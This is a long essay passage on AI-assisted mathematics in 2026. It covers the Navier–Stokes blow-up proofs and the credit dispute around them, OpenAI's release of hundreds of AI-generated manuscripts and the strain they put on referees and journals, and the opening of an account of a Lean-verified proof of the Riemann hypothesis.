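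The infinite parts cancel, leaving f = −3 − (1 − t)². This force changes gently from −4 to −3 while u goes to infinity. To prove C, somebody had to find a flow in which the terms of the real equations cancel this neatly everywhere in space.

### A cascade of layers

Most people looking for a blow-up simulated a promising flow on a computer, then tried to prove that a true solution lay close to the simulated one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces this approach to Thomas Hou and Guo Luo's 2013 work on a frictionless fluid in a cylinder. The approach ran into trouble in February 2026, when three mathematicians, including Vlad Vicol of New York University, proved that friction would stop practically any blow-up with the symmetry that such simulations rely on, as Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest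 equations* reported that June.

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked by hand. They built a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution on its own. In one construction, made with Fan Zheng, the layers are regions of spinning fluid that close in on a single point. The combination, which Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", has a singularity even though none of the individual layers does.

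Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose the force for layer k is a ripple of height 2^(−1.5k), with waves 2^k times finer than the first layer's. Ignoring constant factors, each derivative multiplies the ripple's size by 2^k, so the slope is 2^(−0.5k) and the second derivative is 2^(0.5k). The heights and slopes have finite sums across all layers, but the second derivatives grow without limit. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a force of roughly this smoothness, but the Clay problem requires a force with derivatives of every order.

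Both of the AI-assisted groups started from here. They still had to arrange a cascade whose total force is smooth and, for the Navier–Stokes equations, to do it with friction present. The flow in OpenAI's proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti", as the company describes it. Its energy stays finite because the fast part keeps shrinking. For example, a round core of width r moving at speed 1/r has energy of about r³ × 1/r² = r, so its energy falls as it shrinks and speeds up.

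### What each side says happened

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, took up the cascade method about a year before the dispute. Buckmaster describes their work as a private collaboration that involved neither employer. They used several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Lean confirmed it a week later. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine, and the two began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

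OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) begins its account on 28 August, when the company started training a model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set teams of AI agents to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up without an external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalizing it in Lean.

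Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. Company representatives quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Either way, the proof cost several times the prize, which OpenAI said it would not claim.

Buckmaster had meanwhile heard rumours about himself, and on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge would soon post some results. He spoke to Bubeck and a colleague twice on Sunday 6 September. OpenAI says that it offered to publish at the same time, recognize the pair's priority and show them its prompts. Buckmaster remembers two other proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model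 had found it. He alleges that Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. He says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* gives this part of his account in detail.

He turned down both proposals and published at 11:58 p.m. on Monday, half a day before OpenAI. He apologized for the state of the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". He and Alpöge had wanted several more weeks to make it readable.

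The most serious question was whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts, which they had been feeding into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster said he did not know and was not accusing anyone. He had asked about training and got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication. It thought it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company went further the following evening, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project.

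Buckmaster's suspicion rested partly on the method. He knew of hardly anyone else trying to solve the Clay problem with a smooth force, and he did not think a model would find that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. Three facts weaken this evidence: Statements C and D mention the force explicitly, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. At a press briefing covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied having used the pair's prompts or proofs. He also said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, but agreed that the two sides' methods for Navier–Stokes were similar.

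By OpenAI's own account, the rumour itself did help, because it was the reason the company began its effort that day. Gowers measures a problem's difficulty by the number of hints an expert would need to solve it. News that a famous problem is about to be solved is a useful hint, especially to someone who can put thousands of agents on the problem the same afternoon.

OpenAI's description also shows that its staff steered the work a good deal. They decided which versions of the problem each group would attempt, when to abandon the other problems and which ideas to share. Yet the paper's title page lists only "OPENAI" as the author. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this makes it impossible to separate the contributions of the earlier mathematicians, the company's staff and its agents.

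### Blow-up without a force

Many experts had always thought of the Clay problem as a question about a fluid with no external force acting on it, and *Scientific American* predicted on the day of the announcement that some would call OpenAI's solution, which used one, a loophole. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Tao (2026) listed two new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both obtained with heavy use of AI and formalized in Lean. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had done the same for Navier–Stokes, which closed the loophole.

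The Navier–Stokes proof starts from a computed approximation to a flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao calls this one of the routes that specialists expected. It does not use a cascade, and it is closer in spirit to Hou and Luo's work than to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper runs to 79 pages and that the authors had not yet released the numerical calculation behind it.

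Tao ranked the results by how well people had digested them. The Euler paper came first because it contains a proof that people can read. OpenAI's agents had already proved blow-up for the unforced Euler equations in September, so the paper's value lay largely in that readable argument. The Navier–Stokes paper came next. Its strategy was clear, but Tao thought the paper still needed work to count as a properly written proof.

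### What the Clay Institute will pay for

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must appear in a refereed journal or something equivalent, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. A decision about Navier–Stokes therefore cannot come before autumn 2028.

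The institute returned to the subject on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), after Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI reported in *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) that the prize requires mathematicians to understand a proof as well as a formal check of it. The same rules cover Navier–Stokes, so OpenAI's Lean file would not have earned the prize even if the company had wanted it.

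Under another rule, if a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else published before, the institute may mention that person in the citation or recommend a share of the award for them. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quoted the rule the day after the institute's September statement and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Credit for earlier work was also an issue with the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts that Perelman refused it partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

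### Why scientists fight about being first

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanation of such quarrels in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He found them throughout modern science, starting with Galileo in the early seventeenth century and including Newton's quarrels with Robert Hooke and, over the calculus, with Leibniz. He argued that they arise because scientists must produce original knowledge and then publish it for anyone to use. The only property they keep in a result is other people's acknowledgement that they found it. Denying them that takes away their whole reward, so colleagues see it as an offence against the rules of science as well as against a person. Merton did not think vanity explained the quarrels, since they drew in modest people, and bystanders with nothing to gain often fought harder than the discoverers.

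The events of September fit this account well. Buckmaster spent much of his statement arguing that other people deserved credit. He attributed the idea of the programme to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa was gentler, telling Quanta Magazine that he would have liked to finish the work with Córdoba but was "very happy" for Buckmaster.

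Merton's exchange of knowledge for acknowledgement is fairly recent. *Math after AI* (2026) describes how sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won posts by beating rivals in public equation-solving contests, so they had good reason to keep their formulas secret. Niccolò Tartaglia gave Gerolamo Cardano his solution of the cubic equation only after Cardano swore to keep it secret. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) explains how academies and journals ended this secrecy by crediting a discovery to whoever published it first.

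Gamburd fears that AI companies will drive mathematicians back towards secrecy, and the September events give some grounds for this. A rumour about unfinished work was enough to start a multimillion-dollar effort. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asked whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who decide it isn't safe will have to stop either using the tools or talking about work in progress. The race also made the mathematics worse, at least for a while, because Buckmaster and Alpöge published a paper they knew was barely readable.

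### When anyone can make gold

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expect this system of rewards to collapse. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they call it an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to prove the best theorems and a theorem gives its author a lasting claim to fame. They compare it to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, which turns other metals into gold. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes their conclusion that fighting over the gold becomes pointless and "eventually it can no longer serve as currency". McBurnett also notes that Etingof has disclosed consulting part-time for Anthropic since July, though Etingof says he held his views before then.

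They think the change may do mathematics good. In a summary also titled *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they write that clashing egos have caused much conflict, and that hiring committees should judge a mathematician's understanding, judgement and independence instead of where the theorems came from. A theorem proved with heavy help from AI would count as much as one proved without it. A doctoral thesis would no longer need to contain the first proof of a result.

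Etingof and Gerovitch's paper is dated 5 October, four weeks after an unusually fierce dispute over priority. If AI makes priority worthless, it is odd that two groups using AI fought so hard over it. Part of the reason is that such proofs were still scarce in September, when one company controlled the model and each use cost millions. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) praised the achievement but called it a major problem that nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. Etingof and Gerovitch expect high costs and restricted access to slow the change they describe. Their prediction concerns a time when anyone can prove such a theorem, so September was too early to test it.

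The comparison with gold has a weakness: bars of gold are interchangeable, but there is only one Navier–Stokes problem, and only one group can solve it first. A company that wants attention will still value being first, even if cheaper models make proofs cheap, because fame depends on how many people care about the problem and not on how hard it was to solve.

For peers deciding whom to admire or employ, priority is useful mainly as evidence of ability, and here Etingof and Gerovitch have a stronger case. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on the cascade for several years, and Buckmaster and Alpöge for about one. OpenAI started last and finished Navier–Stokes in four days. The order in which they reached the prize problem reflects OpenAI's 10,000 agents far more than anyone's understanding of fluids. According to *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), written the day after the announcement,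 the profession has assumed that whoever completes the last step of a major problem has earned the right to judge which problems matter. If mathematicians keep treating priority as a measure of insight, a company could therefore buy a say in the direction of mathematics.

### What recognition could follow instead

Fefferman did not follow that rule. He told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved and that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, neither of whom had proved the theorem. Buckmaster and the European Mathematical Society pointed to the same work, and the society added Zheng's name. The people best placed to judge gave credit for the method within days, before anyone had studied the whole proof and without needing a new system of evaluation.

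This is encouraging, though credit was unusually easy to trace in this case. So few people were working on forced blow-up that everyone could see where the idea came from. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature will usually combine ideas from many places, and people may be unable to tell whose they were. Bubeck's remark that OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem by other means raises the harder possibility that some proofs will have no human to credit.

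Credit for a method also depended on someone using it to complete a proof. Quanta Magazine describes Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba as oddballs in their field before September. If no one had overcome the last obstacle, few people outside that field would have heard of the cascade, and it might have been remembered as an ingenious approach that fell short. If AI can quickly test whether a new method works, its inventor may not have to wait years, or depend on a rival, to find out.

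Recognition could also depend on understanding, which computing power does not provide. Gamburd repeats Tao's report that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the August proof to him in half an hour on the telephone. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, nobody had said publicly that they had read all 166 pages of its proof, let alone the 616,000 lines of Lean. A conversation like Tao's quickly shows whether someone understands an argument, however much AI helped to find it. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to hire on this basis, through talks, interviews and long discussions. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) proposes letting anyone who can show an author's command of a work claim co-ownership of it, even after publication.

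Such tests take up experts' scarce time and may be less fair than the system they replace. A correct proof on paper counted equally whoever wrote it, and committees could judge it without meeting the author. Talks and long discussions favour people who are already well connected or who speak well in a foreign language. Gamburd, writing about the eighteenth century, lists mathematicians who rose from humble origins through their work, including Joseph Fourier, a tailor's son, and Jean d'Alembert, a foundling. The École Polytechnique did not admit women, so Sophie Germain followed Joseph-Louis Lagrange's course from the lecture notes, under a man's name. She could do so only because Lagrange's students did not have to prove themselves in conversation.

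## OpenAI's release of 372 results and the shortage of readers

Judging mathematicians by talks and long conversations works only if experts have time for them. On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts for those experts to read. The manuscripts dealt with open problems in number theory, geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, and came from an internal model that nobody outside the company could use. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

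### What OpenAI released

The counts come from the public repository, where OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, one for each problem or family of problems. The announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no totals. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 (about 234) as fully solved and 27% (about 100) as solved in special cases. The remaining 38 or so involve some other kind of progress.

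Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. A month earlier, the Navier–Stokes proof had taken about 10,000 agents and several million dollars.

OpenAI warned in the repository that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues", and some did. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts, which left 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.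 The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the original 722. The true error rate is probably higher, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully in four days.

Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put it at about a third. The two may have counted differently or at different times, since OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs. By either figure, most of the results had no complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended theorems.

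### Counting primes and colouring the plane

The result that impressed people most concerns the prime numbers. A formula predicts how many primes are below a number x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the prediction is never wrong by much more than √x. Before October, nobody could prove that the error stays below x raised to some fixed power less than 1. OpenAI's model proved that it is at most about x^(7/8).

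When x = 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below it. If we ignore smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error to 10⁷⁰, so the first seven or so digits of the prediction must be right. The Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to 10⁴⁰ and guarantee about 37 digits.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The paper is 199 pages long and, unlike most of the others, did not come from the standard procedure. It has a Lean proof whose statement is nine lines long, so a specialist can quickly check that the statement matches the intended theorem. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis gave a much stronger bound. Anyone who had spent those weeks reading the paper had learned its method, but the theorem had been superseded.

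Another result is easier to picture. Suppose someone wants to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The corners of an equilateral triangle with unit sides are all one unit apart, so this takes at least three colours.

Seven points are enough to show that three colours are too few. Two of these triangles joined along a side make a rhombus. With only three colours, the ends of the shared side use two of them, so the two far tips must both have the third. A second rhombus can share one far tip, A, with the first and be turned about A until the other far tips, B and C, are one unit apart. B and C must both have the same colour as A, which breaks the rule.

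In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found a set of more than 1,500 points that needs five colours. A pattern of hexagonal tiles shows that seven are always enough. *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow's (2026) catalogue of the release, lists a proof that five are too few. If the proof is correct, the answer is six or seven.

### The first readers

Two days after the release, the blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short signed reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The contributors chose to write, so the collection is not a survey of the profession. One contributor, Xiaolei Wu, found that OpenAI's list included almost all the major open problems in his part of group theory. He had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT. He had expected this to happen, but about a year later.

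Roman Sauer found his own work in the release. His favourite trick is to replace a space with a kind of layered object related to foliations. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. The model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do, since retreating to whatever seems uniquely human would leave them with less and less.

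Henry Wilton counted at least thirteen problems on the list that he cared a lot about. He expected to need months to check and digest the proofs, and from a quick look, the writing seemed to vary wildly in quality. He argued that mathematicians had built up open problems over decades or centuries as a shared resource, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He thought OpenAI had damaged that resource without giving anyone time to prepare. Henry Bradford worried most about whether bright young people would still have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

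Nobody seems to have counted how many of the manuscripts people have read, and there are only scattered signs of use. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, posted a digest of some results within two days. Somebody repeated the Lean check of the theorem about primes. A new paper soon built on the theorem, as did four other papers in the release. Fortnow's catalogue covers 103 of the groups and 188 papers, but listing a paper takes far less time than reading it.

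Some of the manuscripts depend on one another. One concerns whether an algorithm can tell, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The new proof for fractions takes 62 pages and relies on two other results from the release, so a careful reader has to check three papers. The sign error found on the first day also affected two other manuscripts that relied on the one containing it.

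### Journals close their doors

OpenAI did not send the manuscripts to journals, which Wilton took as a sign that the company considers journals obsolete. But journals already had more submissions than they could handle. *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* took no new manuscripts from 19 October to 8 November. In the publisher's announcement, Sargsyan blames a rise in submissions across the field, driven largely by AI. She describes the pause as part of a joint initiative with five other journals: *Electronic Journal of Probability*, *Electronic Communications in Probability*, *Stochastic Processes and their Applications*, *Bernoulli* and the probability section of *Annales de l'Institut Henri Poincaré*. It is unclear from the announcement whether all five also closed, though Lehalle writes that several journals did.

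The preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers before publication, has the same problem. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, submissions across all subjects rose from about 9,900 in September 2016 to 40,400 in September 2026. They had doubled in the last two years, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up. On 1 October arXiv announced a limit of two submissions per person per month.

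Even so, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that 42,000 papers arrived in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by less than 1%. One month of data is too little to tell whether the limit is working.

Correct papers may be harder to deal with than bad ones. Paper mills, groups that write fake research and sell it to scientists, account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) imagines one that trains an AI system to produce promising mathematical questions in bulk, has other systems try to answer them, and writes up the successes. Referees can reject a false proof by pointing to the mistake, but to reject one of these papers they would have to argue that a correct new theorem is not worth publishing.

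### How long it would take to referee the release

No journal has had to referee OpenAI's manuscripts, but a rough calculation shows how much work it would take. Suppose each of the 719 remaining manuscripts gets two referees. Each referee spends 40 hours on a manuscript without a formal proof, checking the argument and judging its worth, but only eight hours on one with a formal proof, reading the statement and judging the result. Suppose also that 42% of the manuscripts have formal proofs, the same share as for the results.

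| | Manuscripts | Hours per referee | Total hours for two referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Lean proof | 302 | 8 | 4,832 |
| Without a Lean proof | 417 | 40 | 33,360 |
| All | 719 | | 38,192 |

That is more than 22 years of work for one person at 1,700 working hours a year. The model's 372 successes amount to about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro at three hours each.

The 40-hour figure is a guess. A short counterexample would take less time, and the 199-page paper on primes much more. As a rough check, if Wilton's "months" means three months of full-time work, or about 420 hours, his thirteen problems would take him about 32 hours each.

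About 760 mathematicians, each refereeing for 50 hours a year, could get through the whole release in a year, and there are many more mathematicians than that. But only a few people can judge any particular manuscript, and they are already busy. If each of Wilton's thirteen problems took 40 hours, refereeing them all would take him about ten years at the same rate.

Formal proofs would save most of this time. If every manuscript had one, the total would fall to about 11,500 hours, and referees would spend most of them deciding whether the results matter.

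### What readers need from a paper

Lehalle quotes a 2018 lecture in which the mathematician André Joyal looked forward to software checking proofs. Referees would then only have to decide whether a result was interesting, which Joyal thought a better job in many ways. Lehalle thinks referees already spend much of their effort on such questions. Before he and Pierre Cardaliaguet published a paper in 2018, much of the discussion was about whether to split it in two, and nobody questioned the proofs.

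In his account, a paper gives its readers three things. The first is its "intension", his term for the author's choice of problem and angle of approach. The second is a chain of reasoning, and the third is the detailed arguments that support each step. He thinks only the detailed arguments can safely be left to references, computation or Lean.

He illustrates the choice of angle with Pythagoras's theorem. Let a right triangle have short sides a and b and longest side c. One proof fits four copies of the triangle into a square with sides a + b, leaving a tilted square with sides c in the middle. Comparing areas gives

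(a + b)² = c² + 2ab,

and therefore a² + b² = c². Another proof draws a line from the right angle to the longest side, meeting it at a right angle. This divides the triangle into two smaller ones of the same shape, and it divides the longest side into pieces of length a²/c and b²/c. The pieces add up to c, so again a² + b² = c².

Both proofs establish the same theorem, but readers learn different things from them. The first uses only areas. The second uses ratios and also shows where the line meets the longest side. In a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, it divides that side into lengths of 1.8 and 3.2. Someone who knows only that Lean has accepted the theorem has learned neither argument.

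Lehalle also wants authors to point out the weak and strong links in their reasoning. A weak link is a step that prevents the result from being stronger, so it shows others where to try to improve the result. A strong link is a step they could use elsewhere. In the unit distance proof, for example, the use of number fields of high degree turned out to be a strong link, because Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used it to disprove the sum-product conjecture.

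An AI system could label links in this way too, perhaps quite well. Lehalle's point about the choice of problem is harder to answer from the October release. Nobody has to persuade mathematicians that a famous problem matters, so a paper that solves one needs little introduction. Most published papers deal with questions their authors thought up, and they have to explain why those questions matter. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already declared important, so its success is little evidence of whether AI can write the ordinary kind of paper.

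Tao thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it and credit earlier work correctly. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if Lean has verified it. OpenAI's manuscripts name no human authors, so a seminar organizer has nobody to invite to give such a talk. Tao also thinks authors help readers by describing their false starts, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results.

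The release fits Tao's idea of proof abundance best at the middle stages, exposition and refereeing, because Lean can verify proofs quickly and a backlog of results waiting to enter textbooks will take years to form. Tao proposes giving less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and later work.

### The end of the theorem economy

Bessis explains why so few people volunteer for that work. In what he calls the theorem economy, only theorems earn a mathematician a living, even when the concepts behind them are worth more. This did little harm while people needed new concepts to prove hard theorems. He thinks AI has broken the connection between concepts and proofs. In April he gave an example of what happens as a result.

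Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for showing how densely equal balls can fill spaces of 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been formalizing her work for several years when Math Inc., a start-up, used AI to finish the job. Its Lean proof is about 200,000 lines long. The volunteers were angry, partly because the company had built on their work and then gone silent until its announcement.

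They also objected that the code was of little use to Mathlib. A proof becomes part of a library only when someone replaces its one-off definitions with general ones that other people can use. The mathematician could now do this for Viazovska's theorem, but Math Inc. had already taken the credit for the first formal proof, and the profession gives almost no credit for reworking an existing one. Thurston's results had a similar effect on the study of foliations. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers: Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", a collection of theorems with valid proofs that nobody has understood.

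The October release creates the same situation on a larger scale. OpenAI has taken the credit for being first on hundreds of problems and left other people to rewrite the proofs. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that employers and journals should immediately state which activities they will reward, without waiting for the whole profession to agree. This could make rewriting proofs worthwhile.

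Bessis also worries about what he calls the Overhang, all the results that would follow from connecting ideas already in the literature. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, while a language model can train on millions. Sauer's trick, which the model applied to two distant problems, looks like a good example. Bessis thinks most published research connects existing ideas in this way, and that it both produces results and keeps researchers in practice.

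People who make such connections usually introduce new concepts and questions, which gives others more to connect. If AI systems solve the problems without doing this, they will use up the supply of problems. Some of the results in OpenAI's release led directly to others, so the model was not simply using up a fixed supply. But several fields lost many of their best questions in one day, and it will take time to see whether the proofs suggest good new ones.

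### A library that holds every proof

Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof, named an earlier essay on AI *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, after a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Each page has 40 lines of about 80 characters, drawn from 25 symbols, so the number of books has about 1.8 million digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the librarians spend their lives searching for one that makes sense.

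If the books were Lean files and the kernel rejected every one that was not a valid proof, the library would contain a proof of every theorem whose proof fits in a book. A reader who picked a book at random would still be disappointed, because many would prove facts such as 2,417 + 5,806 = 8,223, and an interesting theorem would appear in a vast number of books, with its proof padded by pointless steps.

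Readers would need a catalogue. Borges's library contains every book, so it has an accurate catalogue, but it also has countless false ones that look just as convincing. Readers could use Lean to remove entries that describe a theorem wrongly, but not to choose the most useful of the accurate catalogues, because that depends on what they already know and what they want to find out.

So people in this library would still have plenty to do. They would ask for theorems they cared about, look for proofs they could follow, and write guides for one another. They would also invent terms that made long proofs shorter to explain. Litt noticed early in 2026 that human authors tended to invent such terms as they worked, whereas AI systems usually just continued to the end of the proof. None of these readers would be the first to prove anything, but much of their work would be familiar to mathematicians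 who teach or write textbooks.

The October release was much better organized than this library. People had chosen its problems, OpenAI had sorted the results by subject, and a large minority of them had passed Lean's check. Specialists such as Wilton still faced months of reading. With a good catalogue, he would have known where to start, but he would still have had to read the proofs to learn from them.

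### Letting machines do the reading

One objection is that AI can also write the catalogue and the guides, and it already does some of this. Leech and colleagues judged the importance of the release partly by an AI-made list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, 90 of which the release appeared to solve. Claude has written one such guide, the clearer proof that Fortnow asked for.

Machines have probably overtaken human referees at checking proofs. In November, according to Quanta Magazine, the start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which no single person had fully understood. In the process, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and easy to correct, that human referees had missed. Anthropic took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's last theorem in September, and by 9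 November it could do so in 30 hours.

Bessis grants that AI systems will probably surpass people at everything in mathematics one day, including turning a raw proof into part of a library. Machines could then read one another's proofs and build on them, so the shortage of human readers would no longer slow the production of new mathematics.

Better tools would also help human readers, though perhaps not for long. If AI explanations cut the time to referee each manuscript to a tenth, experts could get through the October release in about 3,800 hours. A release ten times as large would bring the total back to 38,000 hours, and OpenAI can run more copies of its model much faster than universities can train more specialists.

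Tao replies that a result contributes to a field only when people in that field accept it, value it and use it in their own work. Software can filter submissions, but it cannot replace that acceptance. Trombetti has built a website on a similar principle for mathematicians to discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs in public (*ProofForum*, 2026).

This is partly true by definition, because if "acceptance" means that people have taken up an idea, only people can provide it. But mathematicians have always delegated some of the judgement that leads to acceptance. Like Thurston, they cite well-known theorems without reading the proofs, because they trust the people who have. Relying on a machine's check and summary would be similar, and mathematicians would often have better reason to trust the check.

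Acceptance could become a formality if one system ranks the results, summarizes them and recommends what to teach, because mathematicians may approve its choices without knowing enough to disagree. They can guard against this only if some of them have read the proofs closely enough to notice when a summary leaves out the best idea. That takes far fewer readers than refereeing 719 manuscripts would, but it takes people with years of training in each field.

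OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. This would give some mathematicians time to read them, but also give the company a say in which results they read first.

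## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that no one had read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 came without a paper, unlike OpenAI's October manuscripts, which specialists could read if they found the time. He posted a four-page announcement and about 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared the proof correct. Over the following ten days, mathematicians used AI to shorten it and to write hundreds of pages explaining it. Many people expect explanation to remain human work, and this was the first chance to observe that work on a theorem of this importance.

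### What Riemann thought likely

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. When x is 1,000,000, √x is 1,000. The formula gives about 78,628 primes, and the true count is 78,498.

The exact statement concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one bracket for each prime:

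ζ(s) = (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …)(1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …)(1 + 1/5ˢ + 1/25ˢ + …)…

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each way of picking a term from every bracket. For example, picking 1/4ˢ from the first, 1/3ˢ from the second and 1 from all the rest gives 1/12ˢ. Every whole number breaks into primes in exactly one way, so every term of the sum appears exactly once. This is why a function built from all the whole numbers contains information about the primes.

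In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended ζ to complex numbers s = σ + it, including many for which the infinite sum has no value. He was interested in its zeros, the values of s at which ζ(s) = 0. There are zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial because they are easy to find. All the others have σ between 0 and 1. Each of these adds a wave to the error in the prime count, whose height grows roughly like x^σ. These zeros are symmetric about the line σ = 1/2, so a zero with σ = 0.4 would have a partner with σ = 0.6. The error is therefore smallest if every nontrivial zero lies on the line, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all do. OpenAI's October theorem about the primes had ruled out zeros with σ above 7/8.

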